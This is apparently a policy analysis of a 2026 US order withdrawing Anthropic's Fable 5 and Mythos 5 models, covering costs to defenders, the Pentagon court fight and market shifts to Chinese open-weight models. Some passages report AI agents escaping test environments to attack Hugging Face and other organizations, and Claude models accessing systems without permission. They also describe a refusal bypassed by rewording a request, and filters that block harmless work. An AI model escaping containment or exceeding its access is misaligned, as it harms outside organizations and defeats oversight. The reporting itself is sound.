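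The signatories argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" and that no real risk justified it. They also said Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*.

These two claims don't fit together well. If attackers can easily switch to GPT-5.5 or an older Claude model, defenders can too, and neither group loses much. The signatories also joked about how often Fable 5 refused basic security work, so losing it seems unlikely to hurt defenders much. A high s makes withdrawal less useful, but it probably also makes d smaller.

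Moussouris explains the loss better. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Fable 5 refused when Amazon's researchers asked it to review code for security issues. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, after several manual steps, turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris says defenders find flaws, fix them, and test the repairs every day, so she expected any fix to the model to hurt them.

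Part of d therefore comes from what developers do to avoid the next order. If the government punishes a company because its model can find flaws, other companies may weaken their models too. That loss could continue long after the original model returns. Anthropic's new filter, for example, blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Moussouris had seen something similar in 2013, when the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which the United States and dozens of other countries coordinate export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list. Attackers didn't apply for licenses, but the wording was so broad that it also covered people who reported flaws or responded to break-ins. Moussouris served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for them.

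The most direct loss was access to Mythos 5, which vetted organizations were using to find flaws before attackers did. None of them could use it for two weeks. Just Security reports that allied governments were already relying on Mythos to check critical systems, and many foreign users had to wait longer than Americans to regain access. Moussouris is probably right that defenders lost more than attackers in those weeks, because almost everyone with lawful access to Mythos 5 was a defender. Her claim is much less clear for Fable 5, and she gives no figure for how many repairs the order delayed.

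### The government's best reply

A good defense of the order doesn't depend on Amazon's bypass being dangerous. Supporters could argue that Anthropic had released a model with extraordinary hacking abilities to the public, with only its safeguards to prevent misuse. Testers had repeatedly got past those safeguards, and the company itself expected somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually. Meanwhile, banks, hospitals and power companies were running software with thousands of unfixed flaws that Mythos could find. Supporters could conclude that giving these organizations more time to fix the flaws was worth a few weeks of lost sales.

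Officials made a version of this argument. One told Axios that models at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration first, so that it could make sure the government's own security systems were strong enough. Defenders of the argument can also answer the claim that other models would soon catch up. If attackers will have equally good tools in six months, that is a reason to repair as much software as possible before then.

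Whether withdrawal makes people safer also depends on who the attackers are. An essay published by the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) says that at least four other countries have hacking abilities equal or close to America's. Mythos would make their intelligence services somewhat faster, since by some estimates it does in hours what takes other tools weeks, but they can already do a lot of damage without it. A small criminal gang would gain much more. The safety case for withdrawal is therefore stronger against ordinary criminals than against foreign military intelligence, even though Lutnick's letter relied on a rule about the latter.

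But extra time helps only if defenders can use it. For its first two weeks, the June order kept them from using Mythos 5, the best tool for finding flaws. A government that wanted to give defenders time would have suspended Fable 5 and left Mythos 5 with the organizations it trusted. Lutnick did roughly this on June 26, when he restored Mythos 5 to a list of American users, and the order is much easier to defend for the four days after that than for the two weeks before.

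In August, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the government wanted defenders to have the technology "as quickly and at scale as possible" (CyberScoop, *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI*, 2026). Later that month, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that there was only "a limited window" to strengthen defenses (Crellin, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, 2026). They urged leaders to put "cyber-capable AI in the hands of defenders" (open letter, OpenAI website). AI companies have an obvious interest in selling more AI, but the letter and Cairncross's remarks both imply that d is large when defenders lose a good model.

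### What withdrawal cannot reach

Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what people have already done with it. Someone who got working attack code from Fable 5 on June 10 still had the code on June 13. Withdrawal also doesn't affect other companies' models or copies of open-weight models.

People will also get around an order that covers only some users. The R Street Institute points out that a foreign user can hide their location with cheap software, and that an American can ask a question and forward the answer. The worldwide shutdown in June closed these gaps by cutting off everyone, including every harmless user. A narrower order would lower d but would also prevent less misuse.

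The biggest risk that withdrawal doesn't address is inside the AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026). CyberScoop says the agents had escaped from a test environment.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had accessed real computer systems without permission. It later said it was planning an independent review with the evaluation group METR. Crellin reports that by late August, AI models had escaped test environments and breached multiple organizations.

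None of these attacks required a customer, because the models were running on their developers' own instructions. Taking a product off sale wouldn't have stopped the attacks. The June order did restrict some internal use, because it covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but it didn't prevent the company's American staff from running the models in tests.

The incidents also show a limit of Amodei's proposal. Two of his four dangers, loss of control and automated AI research, can arise before a company releases a model, when there is no deployment to block. His essay calls for strong security and prompt reporting of incidents. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its accompanying proposals, says ways to contain or shut down runaway systems need much more work. Rules on how companies isolate the models they test would have done more to prevent the July attack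 than any government power over what they sell.

Withdrawal could even make internal problems harder to notice. Amazon's researchers could examine Fable 5 because Anthropic had released it. While a model is off the market, its developer can keep using it, but most outsiders who might find problems with it lose access.

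## Could the power be used to punish or favor companies?

Officials could fairly easily use the power this way, because a company that can lose its main product by letter has a strong reason to give them whatever they want. It is less clear whether they used the June order to punish or favor anyone. Trump and Hegseth had already acted against Anthropic in February and March, and a federal judge later found that they had unlawfully punished it for its speech. But nobody has published direct evidence that the earlier dispute caused the June order, and some later events suggest that it didn't.

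### How a safety power becomes leverage

Suppose a company earns most of its money from one model, and an official can stop the sales with a private letter. The official then brings up an unrelated matter, such as a military contract or the chatbot's answers about an election. He doesn't need to threaten the company, because it can work out that it might lose far more by refusing than by agreeing. If no published rule limits when he can send the letter, outsiders will struggle to tell whether he sent it for safety or because the company refused.

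Five weeks before the June order, Loesel (2026) argued in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* that a government standing between a developer and its revenue can "extract concessions", and that those concessions can spread to new subjects. Officials might start by asking for guardrails against cyber weapons, and a later administration might ask a company to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X". Loesel works at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, and was writing about reports that the White House might vet models before release.

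Loesel gives the example of China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public chatbots in 2023. Regulators then withheld approval until models reflected "core socialist values", so a registration system became a licensing system. The comparison is imperfect, because an American company could challenge a demand about the opinions its model expresses under the First Amendment. But a company that needs its product back on the market quickly may prefer to change some of the model's answers rather than go to court.

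Writers on the left have a similar worry. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, about the June 2 executive order, argues that the administration governs by controlling access to things people need, "in order to reward allies, punish enemies, and set rules". The essay gives more weight to favoritism than Loesel does. Large AI companies may like a system based on officials' personal discretion because they can get meetings with those officials. They become "trusted partners" while smaller rivals struggle to catch up. The law firm A&O Shearman noticed that the executive order had no criteria for choosing these partners and advised companies to approach the agencies "proactively".

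The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) gives some reasons to take favoritism seriously. David Sacks reportedly helped persuade Trump to delay that executive order after leaving his White House job, and he dropped his opposition once officials cut the review period from 90 days to 30. Some AI developers had also donated large sums to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions from regulation.

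These writers disagree about what to do. Loesel wants voluntary testing, while the Brennan Center, a liberal law institute, wants Congress to set standards. Their agreement about the danger is more persuasive as a result, but it establishes only that officials could abuse the power. Favoritism would also be harder to prove than punishment, because a punished company knows it received a letter, while outsiders wouldn't know that officials had decided against sending one to a friendly company.

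### The fight with the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

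According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei on February 24, 2026, that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk unless it accepted the Department's terms by 5 p.m. on February 27. He also suggested that he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

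Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to the military. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

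Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3. The R Street Institute notes that no American company had received this label before. The government based its case on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official then negotiating with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Three months later, the government made Anthropic switch off its models.

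The measures worried Anthropic's other customers, and more than 100 businesses contacted the company. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The government did this mostly through its power over what agencies and contractors buy, without taking Claude off the market. An export control order on a company's best models would give the government much more leverage.

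### Did the same quarrel cause the June order?

The timing looks bad for the administration. Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation on June 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Lutnick sent his letter nine days later. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that the administration's bad relationship with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether the government was worried about safety or trying "to crush a company it dislikes".

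Officials also treated comparable models differently. The R Street Institute argues that the same jailbreak worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government left alone. Anthropic had reported something slightly different, that other models could find the same flaws *without* a jailbreak. Anthropic's version makes the selective treatment look worse, because it means anyone could get this help from a competitor's model just by asking.

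The administration answered that other models didn't exceed the bar set by Mythos. That is a real distinction, since Anthropic itself had promoted Mythos as exceptional at finding software flaws. And the first company to build a much more dangerous model will always look singled out when the government responds. But Amazon's report didn't show Fable 5 using those abilities, which weakens the administration's answer.

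There are also several reasons to doubt that June was mainly about revenge:

- The order followed Amazon's report of an actual bypass, and officials asked Anthropic to act before they forced it to. A genuine report can still serve as a pretext, but nobody has suggested that officials invented this one.
- Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI was on much better terms with the Pentagon, so this is probably the best evidence against simple favoritism. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI received a request rather than an order, and by then officials had a reason to look evenhanded.
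- Lutnick lifted the order after 18 days, while Hegseth had called his own decision "final".
- The administration was not united against Anthropic. White House officials had discussed working with Amodei on Mythos in April, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

The order's quick end is weak evidence that it wasn't used as leverage, because officials using a shutdown that way would also end it quickly once the company gave in. Anthropic's concessions are more informative. Its published commitments concern testing, jailbreaks and security, not autonomous weapons or surveillance. It also continued its lawsuit against the Pentagon. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a new Anthropic brief on July 6, five days after Fable 5 returned. If officials had hoped the June order would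 end that lawsuit, it did not. Some of the June 30 terms remain secret, so Anthropic may have made other concessions.

Officials most likely acted out of both concern for safety and distrust of Anthropic. The distrust probably made them quicker to assume the worst when Amodei told them the bypass was minor. If Amazon had found the same bypass in a Google model and Google had given the same answer, Lutnick might still have acted, but it is hard to imagine him sending a worldwide order that evening.

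The two disputes have since become harder to separate. Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, also endorsed export controls in October as a way to keep AI companies in line.

### Two rulings on the Pentagon's designation

Hegseth acted under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
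| What they might do | sabotage a system "or otherwise subvert" it | sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (September 25, 2026) |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |

Judge Rita Lin decided the first case, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government then had to show that it would have done the same without the speech.

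Lin found direct evidence of the motive in Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that the real problem was Anthropic's refusal to accept its contract terms. But the government had accepted similar restrictions for two years while giving Anthropic high security clearances. It also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided punishment by signing.

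She also ruled that section 3252, which Congress wrote with hostile actors in mind, didn't cover Anthropic, and that the company should have had a chance to respond first. She wrote that the Department could choose another supplier, but that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics.

The second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. They read Section 4713 as requiring no bad intent, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted by Bot Mutiny). Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch for models the Pentagon was already using. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version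 through training, and that the Department can't keep using old models "trapped in amber".

This reading could cover almost any AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. CCIA, a trade association, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the reading leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

On speech, Katsas relied on the order of events, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a contract. Amodei published a long essay about AI weapons in January 2026, and the negotiations continued. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic rejected the contract term. Katsas had signaled this approach at the May hearing, when he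 told the lawyers to "forget about all the crazy rhetoric", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law's references to sabotage and malice limited it to deliberate deception, and Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She didn't take a position on the speech question.

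### How both rulings can stand

The rulings on the two statutes are compatible. A company that is not an "adversary" can still be "any person" who might manipulate a product. Congress also gave the D.C. court sole authority to review section 4713 decisions, so Lin's ruling didn't bind it. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors build for it, but Lin rejected Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

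The findings about motive are much harder to reconcile, because both courts considered largely the same events. Part of the difference comes from the legal tests. Lin required the government to show that it would have acted anyway, while the D.C. majority required Anthropic to prove causation. The rest comes from how seriously each court took officials' insults. Lin's reading is more convincing for the ban on contractors, which went far beyond changing suppliers and is hard to explain except as punishment. The majority's reading is more plausible for the narrower decision to remove Claude from the Pentagon's own systems.

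Neither ruling is likely to be final. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the D.C. court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, and a rehearing wouldn't guarantee a win for Anthropic. The Associated Press reported that the government was expected to fight Lin's ruling in California. The government's appeal against her earlier, temporary order was on hold while the courts waited for the D.C. decision.

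### What this means for the next shutdown

A court can sometimes act quickly enough to matter. Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, about as long as the June order lasted. The D.C. court issued its final decision 200 days after Anthropic filed. In April it had refused to suspend the designation in the meantime, weighing financial harm to "a single private company" against judges managing military purchases during a war. A company whose main product was off the market for 200 days might not win back many of its customers.

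The D.C. ruling also makes it easier for officials to act against a company before hearing from it. The Department gave Anthropic no advance notice, but the majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic got to respond afterward and failed to change Hegseth's mind. A company may still lose customers before it gets to respond.

Officials who want to punish a company can also hide their motive by saying less. Trump and Hegseth gave Lin a lot of evidence by announcing their anger on social media. Lutnick's letter contained few reasons and, as far as anyone has reported, no insults. Congress has blocked most ordinary challenges to export controls, so a retaliation claim would be one of a company's few options, and it depends on proving why officials acted.

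The company also has to be willing to sue. Anthropic sued the Pentagon ten days after the February announcements, but it never sued over the June order. That may have been good business judgment, since talks were under way. It would also fit if losing a flagship product leaves a company less able to fight than losing government contracts does.

### Doesn't every regulator have leverage?

Health officials can hold up a drug that a company has spent a decade developing, yet few people think drugs should go unchecked. The usual safeguard against abuse is to publish the standards, give written reasons and let an independent body review the decision. If Commerce had published a threshold for dangerous hacking abilities, outsiders could have asked whether GPT-5.5 also crossed it. Written reasons help too, especially if officials have to give them before they act. Lin noticed that Michael's memo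 was written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify.

But the Pentagon case shows that these protections can be weak. Section 4713 had a written definition, required a formal finding that milder measures weren't reasonably available, and provided for notice and judicial review. Hegseth still used it against an American company after a contract dispute, and two of three judges agreed that he could. An official can follow the procedure and still punish almost anyone if the law's definition of danger is broad enough.

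Loesel would rather not create the power and would instead rely on the voluntary testing that Anthropic and OpenAI have done with the Commerce Department since 2024. This would avoid giving officials new leverage over companies, but they would still have export controls, a vague power they have already shown they will use.

Just Security raises the opposite concern, that making the current arrangement mandatory would entrench the large companies that helped design it. That is a good reason to let smaller companies and the public comment on the standards, which they couldn't do with the secret framework. Even a well-written law would leave officials some leverage, because a company that will need their approval again next year has a reason not to criticize them now.

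## Do such orders drive customers to open-weight and foreign models?

Such orders probably drive away a few customers, judging by the June order. Chinese models were already well ahead of American ones on the best-known model marketplace more than two months before the order, mostly because they were much cheaper. Anthropic's sales kept growing after the order. But the June order was a mild test, because the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days and the order ended before most companies could have moved anything important to another supplier.

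### The competitiveness objection

Industry's main objection to withdrawal is a chain of four claims:

1. When a government withdraws a hosted American model, customers learn that they can lose any such model overnight.
2. They start looking for models that nobody can take away from them.
3. Many of the best ones are Chinese open-weight models, so Chinese developers gain.
4. American companies lose revenue, and the United States loses influence over how the world uses AI.

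The chain can break at any point. A bank that no longer trusts Anthropic might simply add OpenAI as a backup, for example.

Within days of the order, analysts began arguing that such moves drive customers to open-weight and foreign models. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, who expected companies and governments to explore non-American models until Washington explained how it would judge frontier models. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research said the order would "push scale for Chinese open-source models". After OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6, the risk-analysis firm RANE warned that such moves could "hand Chinese rivals a victory". Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing platform Arena, told the Associated Press that restricting an American model "can immediately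 create an opening for a Chinese competitor" (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Meet the American techies*).

Anthropic has similarly warned investors in its prospectus that tighter rules in the United States and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026).

The Chinese developer Z.ai used the argument as advertising. While releasing a new open-weight model, GLM-5.2, it posted that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people". Its shares rose more than 30% in Hong Kong on Monday, June 15. The new model was also good news for shareholders, so we can't tell how much of the rise was due to the order.

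### How much trust did the order cost?

The first claim is the best supported. Customers lost a product they were paying for, with a few hours' notice at most, and Legion LegalTech sued over the loss. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, called the episode a "regulatory kill-switch moving from theory to operational fact" and told companies to consider export controls when they buy AI, according to *Quantitative Analysis*, a blog study of the shutdown.

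The order also created work for customers outside the dispute. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to evaluate whether they needed internal controls based on the nationality of their AI users. A company with engineers from a dozen countries might reasonably prefer a model it can use without having to consider their nationality.

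But few businesses could have come to depend on Fable 5 by June 12. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that Forrester, a research firm, judged that this limited Anthropic's direct losses. Anthropic's other models also stayed available, so most customers could go back to the Claude model they had used the week before. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would damage trust much more, so the small effects in June don't show that later withdrawals would be harmless.

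### Locked out of their own company's models

The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from models they had helped to build. Lutnick exempted them for Mythos 5 two weeks later, which suggests he saw a downside to keeping them out.

A foreign researcher choosing between a lab in San Francisco and one in London might now prefer London, which could hurt American competitiveness. A lab might also hesitate to give a foreigner an important job if one letter could stop that person from doing it. Both effects are plausible but untested. Two weeks is too short for many people to change jobs, and departures caused by the order would be hard to distinguish from researchers' usual movement between AI companies.

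### What does a worried customer buy?

Suppose a software company in Toronto lost access to Fable 5 and wants to be sure it won't lose its AI model again. Its options protect against different risks.

It could keep using Claude and set up an OpenAI model as a backup. This would have worked in June, because the order covered only two models from one developer. The backup wouldn't help if the US government restricted every American frontier model at once, and the White House's request to OpenAI two weeks later made that seem less unlikely.

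A customer could rent an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 from a hosting company. If that company stopped offering it, the customer could probably find another host, since several often serve the same model. The number of hosting providers on the marketplace OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 over the past year, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026).

A company could instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. This gives the best protection against withdrawal, but the company has to pay for the hardware and staff.

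Chinese models have political risks too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction foreign models built with stolen American technology, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). It is unclear how much a government could do about weights that people had already downloaded, but a company worried mainly about the U.S. government might not feel much safer with a Chinese supplier.

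Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* notes that Nvidia and Thinking Machines, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, also release American open-weight models. If these improve, customers could get a hard-to-recall model without helping a Chinese developer.

So the second claim is plausible, and some customers have probably acted on it, but most of the evidence is analysts' predictions from the week of the order. *Quantitative Analysis* quotes a more cautious forecast by Poe Zhao, who expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning developers would send some work to GLM-5.2 and keep using other models.

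### Chinese models were already ahead

The best public data on switching comes from OpenRouter, which lets developers use models from dozens of companies through one connection. It publishes how many tokens each model handles. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

OpenRouter's lists of the ten most-used models can be used to compare Chinese and American models before and after the order. The table adds up weekly tokens from snapshots of its *AI Model Rankings* for about April 1 (2026), September 9 (2026), and early November.

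| Snapshot | Chinese models in the top ten | American models in the top ten | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About April 1 | 10.1 trillion tokens (six models) | 3.7 trillion (four models) | 2.7 to 1 |
| September 9 | 63.6 trillion (eight models) | 16.5 trillion (two models) | 3.8 to 1 |
| Early November | 119 trillion (seven models) | 18.6 trillion (three models) | 6.4 to 1 |

Chinese models already had a large lead more than two months before the order. The lead had grown by September, which fits the objection, but it grew much more between September and November, when Fable 5 had been back on sale for months. These lists leave out everything below tenth place, so they show the direction of the change better than its exact size.

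Chinese models handled more tokens than American ones on OpenRouter for 20 straight weeks through September 13, according to *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet Yicai Global. That streak began in the week of April 27, but the top-ten list for about April 1 suggests that Chinese models had also led in at least one earlier week. In the week ending November 22, Chinese models handled about 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

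American companies were part of the shift. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that they sent 4.5% of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models in the first half of 2025, but more than 30% in every week since February 8, 2026, with a peak of 46%. *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, published by the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻, also analyzed OpenRouter data. It found that American companies' use of Chinese models passed their use of American ones in March, and that the Chinese share briefly reached 63% in the first week of July.

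If the 46% and 63% figures are both right and measure the same thing, American companies may have moved sharply toward Chinese models around the time of the order, which would support the objection more strongly than the rest of the data does. The analysts may instead have counted different companies or models. Either way, most of the rise from 4.5% came before June 12.

Use of open-weight models from all countries has followed a similar path. OpenRouter says they handled 31% of its tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. Seven Chinese developers account for 83% of the open-weight tokens, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the same report. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports that open-weight models also processed 56% of tokens in August on a similar service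 run by the software company Vercel, their first majority there.

### Four weeks in June

*Quantitative Analysis* gives weekly figures for the period around the order. The last column below adds up the shares it reports for five Chinese developers: Z.ai, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent.

| Week | Total tokens | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's tokens | Z.ai's share | Five Chinese developers' share |
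|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2–8 | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 4.6 trillion | 0% | 66.8% |
| June 9–15 | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 6.0 trillion | 0% | 67.6% |
| June 16–22 | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 5.7 trillion | 4.7% | 67.2% |
| June 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 5.6 trillion | 6.7% | 65.8% |

The second row includes both Fable 5's launch and the first days of the shutdown. Between the second week and the fourth, Anthropic's share fell by about three percentage points and its traffic by about 5%. It still handled over 20% more tokens in the final week than in the first, before Fable 5 launched, but its share fell because total traffic grew faster.

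If Anthropic had kept its first-week share, it would have handled about 6.1 trillion tokens in the last week, roughly 0.5 trillion more than it actually did. If it had kept its second-week share, it would have handled about 1 trillion more than it actually did. These rough estimates cover all causes of Anthropic's lost share, including new competition, so the order's own effect was probably smaller.

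The blog post concludes that Anthropic's lost share went mainly to Z.ai, but the table only weakly supports this. Z.ai's share rose from zero to 6.7% over the month, but the combined share of the five Chinese developers fell slightly, as DeepSeek dropped from 28.9% to 22.1% and Tencent from 13.6% to 10.6%. Z.ai may well have picked up some former Fable users, but many of its new customers probably came from other Chinese models.

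These figures count only prompt tokens, the text that users send to a model, and leave out the model's replies. Z.ai's zero in the first two weeks can't be right, because the blog's daily figures show an older Z.ai model, GLM-5.1, handling about 63 billion tokens a day, which would be almost 2% of the first week's traffic. The weekly table probably includes only the most popular models. The totals look about right, since OpenRouter reports 5.4 trillion tokens for the first week of December and Yicai Global reports 127 trillion for a week in September. The shares are harder to confirm and should be treated as approximate.

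### Was it the order, the price or the new model?

The release of GLM-5.2, rather than the order, seems to have brought in most of Z.ai's new users. On Monday, June 15, the first working day after the shutdown, GLM-5.1 handled 50 billion tokens, fewer than usual. Traffic should have risen that day if developers had rushed to Z.ai because they had lost Fable 5. Z.ai's traffic jumped to 262 billion tokens on Tuesday, when it announced GLM-5.2, and to 600 billion on Wednesday, when it released the weights.

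The order may still have made customers more curious about GLM-5.2. Vercel's Harpreet Arora told CNBC that customers took up the model faster than any other the company had tracked in 2026, with about 80 times as many using it by the end of its first full week, according to Quartz. Growth like that is easier from a small start, but the news about Fable 5 very likely helped at least a little.

GLM-5.2 had other attractions. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that it cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5 and beat Anthropic's coding tool at detecting software flaws in a test by the security firm Semgrep. But it used about 42,000 tokens where GPT-5.5 used 16,000, so the saving on a finished task was smaller than the difference in list prices.

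Price explains the longer trend better than fear of the government does. In June, DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens of output from its V4 Pro model, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5, according to Gordon. Companies that publicly switched have mostly cited cost. The startup Lindy said moving from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek cut the cost of running its AI by 90%, and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Alibaba's Qwen model "fast and cheap", eWeek reports. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also cited cost.

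Agents make the price differences matter more because they use more tokens. An agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step. OpenRouter found that the average agent request in October carried about 24 times as many tokens as a request from a person.

New releases also lead customers to switch models when every American model is on sale. The investor Tom Tunguz describes how the lead among open models passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi, before new models from Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek shifted the market again. In July, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. People downloaded its Kimi app more than 930,000 times in the following week, triple the previous week's total, according to an estimate cited by Chan and O'Brien. Demand was so high that Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers.

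People who raise this objection usually count the customers that a withdrawn model loses but ignore what competitors learn from a model that stays on sale. The Trump administration accused Moonshot of using "covert" methods to build Kimi K3 from Fable. If that is true, selling Fable 5 helped a Chinese competitor catch up, and keeping it off the market for longer might have slowed Moonshot down. Beijing rejects such accusations.

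So the third claim is half right. Use of Chinese open-weight developers' models has grown enormously, but the evidence links most of that growth to low prices and good new models, and only a small part could have come from the June order.

### Why OpenRouter isn't the whole market

Developers usually choose OpenRouter to compare models and switch between them easily, so they are more likely than other customers to respond to a lower price or a sudden shutdown. A large company with a contract for Claude usually gets it directly from Anthropic or through a cloud provider, and OpenRouter doesn't see that traffic. OpenRouter itself warns that its rankings don't describe the whole market and that token counts don't measure users or spending. Some models near the top of its lists are free.

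OpenRouter is also tiny compared with Anthropic. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that as of July it was earning about $140 million a year from a fee of around 5%, which implies that customers were spending roughly $2.8 billion a year through it. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* reports that Anthropic's revenue was by then running at more than $65 billion a year. Even if half the money spent through OpenRouter went to Anthropic, that would be only about 2% of Anthropic's revenue.

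The Chinese lead is larger in tokens than in requests. Among the top ten models in early November, Chinese models handled more than six times as many tokens as American ones. But in the week of November 2, the four Chinese developers OpenRouter listed together received about 47% of requests, compared with about 39% for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combined.

OpenRouter reports that closed models still take nearly three-quarters of spending on its platform, even though open-weight models handle most of the tokens. Codesota (2026) estimated that Anthropic had 12.3% of tokens but 46.3% of spending in April. In August, Fortune (2026) gave nearly the same figures, about 12% and roughly half. The numbers are so similar that Fortune may have been using the April data, so they don't establish that the order had no effect on Anthropic's position.

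### What American businesses paid for

Ramp, which helps businesses manage their spending, has data closer to revenue because it tracks what its customers pay for AI. In July, 6.1% of the customers that bought AI paid for a service that runs open-source and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January (Nolan, 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*).

That growth is small next to the change on OpenRouter, and it didn't come at Anthropic's expense. In July, the month after the order, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points to 43.5%, the largest gain of any AI company. OpenAI's rose by 0.23 points to 39.7%. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on either company.

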